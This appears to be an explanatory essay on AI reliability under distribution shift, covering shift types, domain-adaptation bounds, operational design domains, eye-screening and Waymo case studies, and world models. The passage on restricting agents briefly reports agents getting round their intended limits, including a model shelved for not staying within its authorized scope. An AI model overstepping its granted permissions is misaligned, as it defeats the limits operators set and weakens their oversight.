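# Keeping AI reliable when conditions change: restricted domains, world models and human oversight

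## Why learned systems fail when conditions change

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its developers gather data, such as photographs labelled with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the data. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. The method works remarkably well on cases like those in the data, but there is no assurance that it will work as well when the cases change, as they eventually do when cameras age, hospitals buy new scanners or a car crosses a border.

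Distribution shift is the difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. A pattern failure is an error the system makes because a pattern that held in training no longer holds in use. These failures usually come without warning, since the system still answers in its usual form and often with its usual confidence.

Engineers have three main responses. They can restrict the system to its operating domain, the stated conditions in which they have validated it. They can use a world model, a representation that predicts how a situation will change, including under actions nobody has taken yet. Or they can have people check the system's decisions and change them where necessary. Each response has drawbacks, and choosing among them requires a fairly precise understanding of what goes wrong.

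### Three forms of distribution shift

A classifier takes an input x (a photograph, an email, a patient's symptoms) and predicts the correct answer y, called the label. It is trained to estimate p(y|x), the probability of an answer given the input. How often each input occurs is p(x), and how often each answer is correct is p(y). The full description of the data, p(x, y), can be factored as either p(y|x)p(x) or p(x|y)p(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts in the standard way, by which factor changes while the other in its pair stays the same.

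In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the model has seen few images like these. Most of the causes they list are mundane, such as a blurred camera, more fog than expected, a software module that supplies Celsius to a system expecting Fahrenheit, or an American car driven on British roads.

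In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Suppose fever and cough appear together in 80% of flu patients and 10% of other clinic visitors. In winter, when 30% of visitors have flu, 77% of those with both symptoms have it. In summer, when only 2% of visitors have flu, that figure falls to 14%. A program that learned in winter will therefore diagnose far too much flu in July, even though the symptoms of the disease have not changed. This error is comparatively easy to repair, because statisticians can estimate the new p(y) from unlabelled inputs and correct for it.

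In concept shift, p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. For example, a reader may welcome a newsletter one year and consider it spam the next, so the correct label changes even though the emails are identical. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what the model was trained to estimate.

Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues point out that a hospital robot that switches from dealing with staff to dealing with patients will meet new inputs and new meanings together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) says that the covariate and label shift assumptions are popular partly because they are easy to compute with, and notes that critics find neither sufficient on its own for common tasks.

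### A classifier that learns the background

Consider a common situation, with invented numbers. A program has to tell two kinds of animal apart in photographs, and it can use either the animal's shape or the background. Shape gives the right answer 90% of the time in any setting. Background gives the right answer 95% of the time in the training photographs, because the photographers happened to find one animal mostly on grass and the other mostly on sand.

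A training procedure that keeps whichever rule makes fewer mistakes will keep the background rule. Letting it combine the cues gives the same result, at least if they err independently. The cues would then disagree on 14% of the training photographs, and background would be right in about two thirds of those, so the best combined rule is to follow background every time.

If someone then uses the program where the animals stand on different ground, and the background indicates the right animal only 20% of the time, the program's accuracy falls to 20%. That is worse than the 50% it would get by guessing at random. A rule based on shape would have been right 90% of the time.

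As a standard precaution, developers hold back part of their data during training and score the finished program on it. This catches memorisation, because a program that had only stored its training photographs would do badly on new ones. But the held-out photographs came from the same photographers in the same places, so background again gives the right answer in 95% of them, compared with 90% for shape. The test therefore favours background, which is the wrong choice for the new place. A larger held-out set would measure the two scores more precisely but wouldn't correct the choice, because none of its photographs come from the new place.

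For the whole photograph, this is covariate shift, because cows on sand have become more common but are still cows. For a program that uses only the background, it amounts to concept shift, because sand used to mean one animal and now mostly means the other. The relation a program relies on can therefore reverse even when the true relation between picture and animal stays the same.

Relying on background can be less accurate than relying on shape even when only a small share of the photographs comes from the new place. If that share is q, background's overall accuracy is 95% minus 75q percentage points, which is below shape's steady 90% when q is more than one fifteenth.

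Larger experiments show a similar but less stark pattern. A Stanford team tested more than 500 image models, including animal-species classifiers, on five measures of reliability. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that funded the work, reports that almost every change to training improved one measure and left the others roughly unchanged. For example, training on slightly edited copies of the images helped with mildly altered data but gave no clear gain in recognising foreign data. The most promising exception was to start from a model that had already learned from a broad collection of images or, better, images with text. This raised the team's combined score by over 10%, but slightly reduced performance on data like the training data. Testing only on held-out data of that kind discourages this trade-off, because it measures the loss and not the gain.

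### Marcus's experiment of 1998

The problem predates today's systems. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) examined whether networks of simple connected units could explain human reasoning without any mechanism for symbols and variables, a question disputed in cognitive science. One of his tests used the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

Marcus built a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units and had it copy strings of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 strings, it mastered the task. When he trained it only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0, it failed systematically on odd numbers. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples did not help. Adults whom Marcus informally tested on a five-digit version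 copied the odd string without trouble.

His explanation lies in the arithmetic of backpropagation, the usual training algorithm. It changes each connection by

learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit.

The last input unit was 0 in every training example, so the product was always 0 and the unit's connections kept their random starting values. The algorithm also adjusts the connections into each output unit independently of the other outputs, so training the network to copy the first nine units did not help it copy the tenth.

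Marcus did not call the network's answer wrong in any absolute sense. The last output digit was always 0 in the training data, so the rule "copy even numbers, subtract one from odd numbers" fits every example as well as "copy" does. The final 0 is a cue like the background, except that it was perfectly reliable in training.

Later studies have had more success. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) reran a five-digit version with four models and found that a convolutional network does generalise to odd numbers. This network slides one small set of weights along the string, so what it learns at one position applies at all of them. The result does not contradict Marcus, whose argument covered models that train each connection independently. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) found that generalisation depends heavily on how the inputs are encoded. With a separate unit for every symbol, the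 learner could not extend a sameness rule to new symbols, but it partly succeeded when each symbol was spread over several units. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that learned equality and applied it to items outside the training sample. The networks even solved a layered version of the problem after training only on the basic one.

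Some neural networks can generalize beyond their training examples, but in the successful cases something other than those examples supplied the missing information. The convolutional network copies odd numbers correctly because its designers built in the assumption that every position follows the same rule. That assumption would have made it fail if the true rule had been "subtract one from odd numbers".

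Marcus draws a much wider conclusion. In the interview *Not on the Best Path*, he agreed with Hoffmann's suggestion that present-day multilayer networks still have the flaw, citing work by six Apple researchers in which language models broke down far enough from their training data. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus connects the 1998 result to a car crash analysed by the computer scientist Phil Koopman. The driving system had no training pictures of an overturned double trailer and, in Koopman's account, failed to recognise it. The crash is a fair example of a pattern failure, but an experiment on small networks cannot establish what far larger ones do. Training on a large part of everything people have written also covers many cases that would once have lain outside the training data, and only tests on current systems can show how they handle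 the rest.

### What a guarantee would need

A developer about to move a classifier to a new place would like a ceiling on how badly it can do there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one. They call the old conditions the source and the new ones the target, and they assume plenty of labelled data from the source and little or none from the target. For a classifier h from a family H, meaning all the classifiers that the training procedure could have produced,

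$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error rate of h in the target, which the developer wants to know. The first term on the right is its error rate in the source, which an ordinary held-out test measures.

The middle term is a distance between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in the family and count how often they disagree, once in the source and once in the target. The largest change in that rate, over all possible pairs, is the middle term. No labels are necessary, because anyone can see that two programs disagree without knowing which of them is right. In practice Ben-David and colleagues approximate the distance by training yet another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs; the more easily it succeeds, the further apart the two are. (Working from finite samples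 adds one more term, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.)

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both domains follow the same labelling rule and the family contains that rule. If no classifier does well in both domains, λ is large, and no amount of source data will produce a good target classifier.

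Suppose the family in the animal example contains just two classifiers, shape and background, and that the cues again err independently. The classifiers disagree on 14% of the photographs in training and 74% in the new place, so the middle term is 0.60. Background's source error is 0.05. Shape has the smallest combined error, so λ is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The bound on background's error in the new place is therefore 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.85, and its true error there is 0.80.

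A developer with unlabelled photographs from the new place could work out the 0.05 and the 0.60. Their sum, 0.65, is lower than the true error, so without λ it is not a guaranteed upper limit on the error.

λ cannot be estimated without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target. Source labels cannot replace them, because in general the target's labelling rule need not match the source's. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier. The extreme case is pure concept shift, where p(x) is the same in source and target and the middle term is therefore zero. λ is then at least as large as the share of cases whose right answer has changed, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal that change.

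In practice, people assume that λ is small based on what they know about the subject. Ben-David and colleagues did this in their own experiments, which classified Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics as positive or negative. They treated λ as negligible, arguing that one good classifier for all products probably exists because people use similar words to praise different products. As the theory predicts, classifiers did worse on clothing reviews when they had learned from more distant kinds of product. The theory's numerical bound on the error was less useful, because for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The bound is also loose in the animal example, where it is 0.90 for shape but the true error is 0.10.

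Later theory has extended the result beyond two-way classification without removing the difficulty. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) matches inputs from the old conditions with their nearest counterparts in the new ones and compares the labels in each pair. This gives a definition of concept shift that researchers can estimate from data, but the estimate still requires labels from both the old and new conditions.

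### What an unfamiliar case costs

Error rates alone do not decide whether a system is fit to use. A misfiled holiday photograph and a missed pedestrian are both single errors. For comparing remedies it helps to write the expected harm per use from unfamiliar cases as a product:

**q × f × (1 − c) × L**

Here q is the share of uses that are unfamiliar, f is the failure rate on those uses, c is the share of those failures caught in time, and L is the loss from each failure that gets through. Suppose the animal classifier handles 1,000 photographs and 50 are from the new place, so q is 0.05. If it gets 40 of those 50 wrong, f is 0.8. If a ranger catches 30 of those errors in time, c is 0.75 and ten get through. The expected harm is 0.01 × L per photograph.

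Restriction lowers q by keeping the system away from unfamiliar cases. World models lower f by giving the system or its developers something to reason from when the old regularities no longer hold. Oversight raises c. Because the factors multiply, any one remedy would be enough if taken far enough, and halving q helps exactly as much as halving f.

None of the factors is easy to estimate. Restricting a system to its operating domain does not bring q to zero, because the model may have learned only part of the domain that engineers specified. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's domain, but a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside it and may be just as unfamiliar. Refusing unfamiliar cases would lower q, but the system would first have to recognise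 them, which is also hard. Estimating f is difficult for the same reason as estimating λ, since measuring failure rates in new conditions requires labels from those conditions. Finally, c depends on people who may be tired, hurried or too ready to trust the machine.

The factors can also change together. A filter that removes the obviously odd cases may leave failures that look normal, which a human checker is least likely to notice, so q and c both fall. When thousands of copies of one program are in use, a single cause can make them all fail at once, which L does not show if it is an average loss per failure. The product also leaves out the work that a remedy leaves undone, so a system that refuses every case has a q of zero even though it does no work.

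The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021), in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, observed that just about every successful deployment of AI either has "a person somewhere in the loop" or is one where very little is lost when the system fails. In other words, c is high or L is low. This is a practitioner's generalisation about the field in 2021, and he gives no count of deployments to support it. Neither expedient makes the system itself any better at unfamiliar cases. Brooks later repeated the point about people in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the person in the loop may be the one the system is helping. His third law discusses "carefully boxing in" an AI system, which is a way to lower q.

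## The case for restricting where a system may operate

Safety engineers hold that a claim of reliability means nothing without the conditions it applies to. For example, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, estimates from police records that human drivers in the areas where its cars operate have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A driver with a rate of 4 would be much safer than average in San Francisco and about twice as dangerous as average in Phoenix. A driver's crash rate therefore has to be judged against the conditions they drive in, and the same is true of a machine's error rate.

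Under restriction, developers let a system work only in conditions where they have shown how it behaves. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this means keeping the target the same as the source. The error rate they measured in testing is then also the error rate in use, up to sampling error, and the unknown λ no longer matters.

A system restricted to a suitable domain can be useful even if it has not learned the right thing. The animal classifier that relies on backgrounds works better than one that relies on shape, as long as it is used only where its photographers worked. This approach depends entirely on someone drawing the boundary correctly and then keeping the system inside it.

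### Drawing the boundary

In driving, the usual reference is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. It defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, including geography, weather, time of day and the type of road and traffic. The standard's levels of automation depend on the ODD. A Level 4 car does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only inside its ODD. A Level 5 car, which does not exist, would have no such limits.

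The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the method in more detail in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The developer first defines the operating conditions for the whole system, then defines them more finely for the part that learned from data. A pilot would describe a landing by its weather and runway, but a vision model that helps with the landing also needs limits on brightness, contrast and camera blur from vibration. The model's domain can be narrower than the aircraft's, for instance with stricter weather limits, if that is where the model performs well enough.

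Next the developer collects data to match the description. EASA asks for complete, representative data, with independent sets for training, validation and final testing. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets the guidance as requiring proof that the domain contains no critical gaps. The developer then tests the system inside the domain, including at its edges.

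A monitor has to check during use whether the system is still within its limits, and developers have to decide in advance what happens when it is not. This fallback depends on the setting. A taxi can usually pull over and stop, an aircraft, which can't stop, has to hand control to a simpler system or a pilot, and a screening program can send the patient to a doctor. Developers widen the domain once they have evidence that the system works in the new conditions, which they commonly get by running it there under supervision.

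The first step, describing the conditions in which a system may operate, is often the hardest. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) observes that experts usually write this description early in development and often leave it incomplete. The range of a single parameter may be obvious, but the connections between parameters are much harder to list. For example, a car's tightest safe turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. A table of separate ranges can permit both low sun and wet roads without anyone having considered the glare they produce together.

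Christensen and colleagues propose building the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition inside the domain becomes an anchor point, with a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new condition x is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

which is high if x lies close to one anchor or fairly close to several. The condition counts as inside if the score reaches a threshold. Where a recorded condition from outside the domain scores too high, the method shrinks the bell that contributes most and repeats until the score is low enough. Low sun on a wet road is then outside until someone has recorded something like it.

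Developers set the threshold using further records from inside the domain and a stated limit on how many of them may be wrongly excluded. A tighter boundary excludes more legitimate work, and stating the limit makes this tradeoff explicit. The method cannot help with a condition that nobody thought to measure. If no parameter describes roadworks, for example, the method cannot distinguish a road with them from the same road without them.

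Aviation regulators have not yet turned any of this into binding rules. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", but its concept papers are guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a study of that guidance, finds that it gives developers only limited help in defining these domains. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with no person present. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 the agency had not yet answered the comments on its proposed rules or published a second proposal, which will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

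### How much evidence a condition needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A system with 300 clean trials may still fail 1% of the time. To claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 clean trials. A single failure among them raises the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/n.

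The trials also have to match the conditions of use. Suppose a delivery robot has made 3,000 trips without a failure, 2,900 by day and 100 by night. The bound for the whole record is 0.1%, but it applies only to that mix of trips. For night trips alone, the bound is 3%. A robot that failed on 2% of night trips would still have a 13% chance of completing all 100. If the operator then made half of all trips at night, the overall failure rate would be at least 1%, ten times the bound for the whole record.

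A small domain is easier to validate mainly because it contains far fewer combinations of conditions. Suppose engineers describe a road by five features, such as speed and lighting, and divide each into four bands. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in each would take 3,000 trials without a failure per combination, or about 3.1 million in total. If the system may operate in only two bands of each feature, there are 32 combinations and the total falls to 96,000. Halving the range of every feature therefore reduces the number of trials by a factor of 32.

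In practice, engineers do not start from scratch for every combination of conditions. They argue that some conditions make no difference, so a thousand incident-free trips on Tuesdays also count as evidence about Wednesdays. Such arguments can be good, but like a small λ, they are assumptions about what carries over from one condition to another.

Waymo's safety record illustrates the rule. Up to March 2026, its driverless cars had no crash with a serious or fatal injury in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. The miles and the rates for human drivers below are published by Waymo, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

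| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.15 | 7.8 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0.56 |

In Los Angeles, the upper bound is well below the human rate. In Atlanta, it is more than twice the human rate, because human drivers covering the same distance would have had no such crashes about 29% of the time. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's comparison of no crashes in Atlanta with 1.2 expected, which is accurate but very weak evidence. Atlanta's figures for all injury crashes are more informative because these crashes are more common. Waymo had about five, compared with about 35 expected at the human rate.

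### Refusing individual cases

Limits on place and weather are coarse. Within its domain, a system can also decline individual cases that it is likely to get wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure it by coverage, the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a program makes 80 errors on 1,000 cases, an error rate of 8%. If it refuses the 200 cases on which it is least confident, and these contain 60 of the errors, its coverage falls to 80% and its error rate on the accepted cases is 20 in 800, or 2.5%. Refusing 200 cases at random would have left the error rate at about 8%. The gain comes entirely from the program's tendency to be less confident on the cases it gets wrong, and a confidence ranking that worked on familiar cases can fail on unfamiliar ones.

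The error rate and the share of cases accepted are each misleading without the other. A program can reach almost any error rate by accepting only the easiest cases. How many it should refuse depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with an error. If an error does harm L and a refusal does harm R, the program should refuse whenever its probability of error is greater than R/L. If an error is 50 times as harmful as a refusal, the cut-off is 2%. If refusals become five times as harmful and errors stay the same, the cut-off rises to 10%, so the program should accept more doubtful cases.

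### Eye screening in America and Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and can cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. The IDx-DR system checks photographs of the eye for this damage and gives a result without a specialist reading them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported its decisive test in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system, and the company paid for the trial.

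The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. The company froze the software beforehand, and ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after brief standard training. An independent reading centre assessed the same patients using wider photographs and scans of the retina. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, exceeding the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% that the investigators had set in advance.

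The domain was narrow. The trial excluded people already diagnosed with retinopathy, people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, and people who had had retinal laser treatment or surgery. Staff used the system with one model of camera to answer one question. If an image was too poor for the system to give a result, staff could dilate the patient's pupils and try again. Of the 852 patients with a complete reference reading, the system gave a result for 819 (96.1% coverage) and no result for 33.

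Those exclusions did little harm, because people with symptoms or an earlier diagnosis should see an eye specialist anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system in April 2018 for adults without a previous diagnosis. Restricting the domain made its error rate known and acceptable for screening, but the system still missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease.

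Refusals were a much heavier burden when Google's researchers took a similar system to clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used it at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019. In the first six months the system refused 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many of the clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs, and the developers had set a high standard of image quality to avoid wrong answers.

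The refusals worked as the designers intended, but each one meant that the nurse had to spend time on another photograph or tell the patient to see a specialist elsewhere, which could take a day of travel and missed work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph themselves. The refusal rates of the two systems are not strictly comparable, since the American trial counted patients and the Thai study counted images. The Thai system is also old, but its lesson about the burden of refusals still applies, because R is much larger for a patient who lives far from a specialist, and a quality standard that suits one clinic can be wrong for another.

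### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxi service is the largest test of restriction in public use. Its taxis run without a driver in areas that the company has selected, mapped and tested, and by March 2026 they had driven 220.6 million miles without one. Waymo reports that its taxis had 94% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have over the same distance (about 3 instead of about 50), 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

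The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 340 expected at the human rate. They had 73 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 139 expected. A car that never runs a red light avoids nearly all the crashes that running one would cause, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

The reliability of these figures depends on the human benchmark. Waymo bases it on police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It weights the benchmark towards the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas. Its cars therefore do not look safe merely because they avoid difficult cities. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous.

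Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73% rather than 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

Waymo employees also wrote the main peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Company authorship is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check the crash count because operators must report crashes to the federal government and Waymo lists which of those reports it used.

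The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own count of Waymo's crashes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure.

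Results varied by city, which shows that an overall average can hide considerable variation within an operating domain. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo, however, reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and crash severities, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may explain part of the gap.

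One objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now. Insurance claims offer a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which the cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. They had 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

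There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than typical human drivers where they operate, but it covers only Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators, so it cannot give crash rates. A good average can also hide particular weaknesses, and Waymo's cars have had trouble with flooded roads, freeways and school buses.

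### The price of staying inside

The cities in Waymo's safety data get no significant snow, so the data can't show how safely its cars would drive through a northern winter. People who live with such winters have to wait for somebody to gather that evidence, and the wait can be long. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. According to IIHS, driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, with limited operation in Austin from 2024.

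If the cars are as safe as they appear, delaying their expansion means more people are injured. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. A regulator who keeps the service out of a new city prevents any unfamiliar failures there, but also gives up the reduction in crashes. Nobody knows in advance whether that reduction will carry over to the new city, but a period of supervised driving there can test this without making public safety depend on the answer.

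Restricting where a system may operate can also be unfair. Developers gather evidence first where data are plentiful and customers can pay, so places with poor roads or badly lit clinics come last, even when they have the fewest drivers or doctors. The people who need the system most may get no benefit from it, and its average error rate won't reflect this because that rate covers only the cases the system accepts.

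### Restricting agents

A general-purpose language model does not have an operating domain in the sense of J3016. Its input can be any text, so nobody can list the relevant conditions, let alone collect data for each combination. Giving the model a narrow task helps only to a limited extent. If a company deploys it only to handle refunds, customers will still write to it about anything, in any language, and some will try to trick it.

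Developers can control what the system is able to do far more precisely. This matters most for agents, models that act through software tools, for example by running programs or sending messages. The refund agent can have permission to look up orders but not change them, or to pay out at most $50. In the formula for expected harm, such limits mainly reduce L, the loss from each failure, and may leave q, the share of unfamiliar cases, almost unchanged. They also have the usual drawback, since an agent that cannot change an order has to pass that work to someone else.

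Where possible, it is clearly better to have other software enforce a limit than to rely on instructions to the agent. A $50 limit on refunds holds regardless of the agent's judgement if the payment system rejects anything larger, but a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions holds only as long as the agent follows them. Enforced limits can still have gaps, though, and a useful agent needs fairly broad permissions. An agent that maintains a company's software must be able to alter files, and no simple rule separates every change the company wants from every one it doesn't.

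For such work, restriction depends on the agent staying inside its limits. A road vehicle's geographic boundary does not, because a taxi cannot look for gaps in its map, but an agent trying to finish a task may find a way to do so that its developers did not intend. This is already a problem. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

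Under the rule of three, a developer needs 30,000 independent tasks without a violation to support a claim that an agent oversteps its permissions in at most one task in 10,000. Even if that claim is true, a service that handles a million tasks a day could have 100 violations daily. The test tasks must also resemble the ones that users will set, which nobody can predict for a general-purpose agent.

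## The case for building world models

A car moving at 8 metres per second on a dry road can stop within 4 metres if its brakes take 8 m/s off its speed every second. On a wet road, where the tyres have half the grip, it needs 8 metres. A system that learned to brake only from recordings of dry roads may have learned the rule "brake 4 metres before the line", which fails when the road is wet. A system that represents speed, grip and distance separately, and how they are related, can work out the new stopping distance by changing the value for grip, without needing a recording of a car braking in the wet.

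The central argument for world models is that a system representing causes and mechanisms can reason about an unfamiliar case instead of matching it to an old one. This should lower f, the system's failure rate on unfamiliar cases. The argument assumes that the mechanism stays the same when conditions change, and that the system can detect what has changed. For example, a formula for stopping distance helps only if the car detects that its grip has halved.

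### What people mean by a world model

*World Models*, a 2026 survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, traces the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which one module learned to predict the next input from earlier inputs and actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, still use the term in this narrow sense. They mean a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, usually paired with a second function that predicts the reward. Outside reinforcement learning, people now use the term for almost any general-purpose simulator.

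Gary Marcus wants AI to use explicit representations that people can inspect, showing which objects exist, their properties and how they affect one another. An engineer could open such a model, find the figure for tyre grip and correct it. This fits his older complaint about networks that lack a mechanism for symbols and variables. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he hopes for machines that combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the power of modern computers, but he doesn't expect generative AI to provide them. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* replies that people may not have tidy world models either. On this view, human thinking is a messy set of patterns that approximates a formal model when it goes well, so a network might do the same without anyone writing the model down.

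Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses "world model" to mean something that a network learns for itself, mostly by watching video. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the representations of later frames rather than their pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact position of every blade of grass is not, and a model that predicts pixels has to deal with the grass too. LeCun thinks language models are useful, especially for writing code, but *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (The News International) quotes him as saying that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead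 end in July 2026.

Developers of generative simulators want their models to produce pixels. *Atlas* (2026), the announcement of a new model from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, describes world models as systems that "generate, reconstruct, and simulate any possible world". Atlas can produce up to a minute of video from one or more images, and World Labs offers it for visual effects as well as robotics. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, would not call a video generator a world model, because it models too much detail to be good for planning.

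These differences affect how people can check a model. Engineers could read the kind of model Marcus wants, but they can judge LeCun's kind only by its predictions and by what a robot achieves with it. Anyone can watch a simulator's video, but a scene can look right even when its physics is wrong.

LeCun's own company has so far added little public evidence. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. At that point it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, though LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a model of images and language, in December 2025. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it "starts with fundamental research" and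 should not be expected to release a product in three months. In September 2026 its head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase" but would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. V-JEPA 2, the source of the robot results below, dates from LeCun's and Rabbat's time at Meta.

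### Planning with a world model

A system plans with a world model by trying out actions in the model before it takes one in the world. An encoder E turns the current observation oₜ, such as a camera image, into a state sₜ. A predictor P then gives the next state for a candidate action aₜ:

$$s_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

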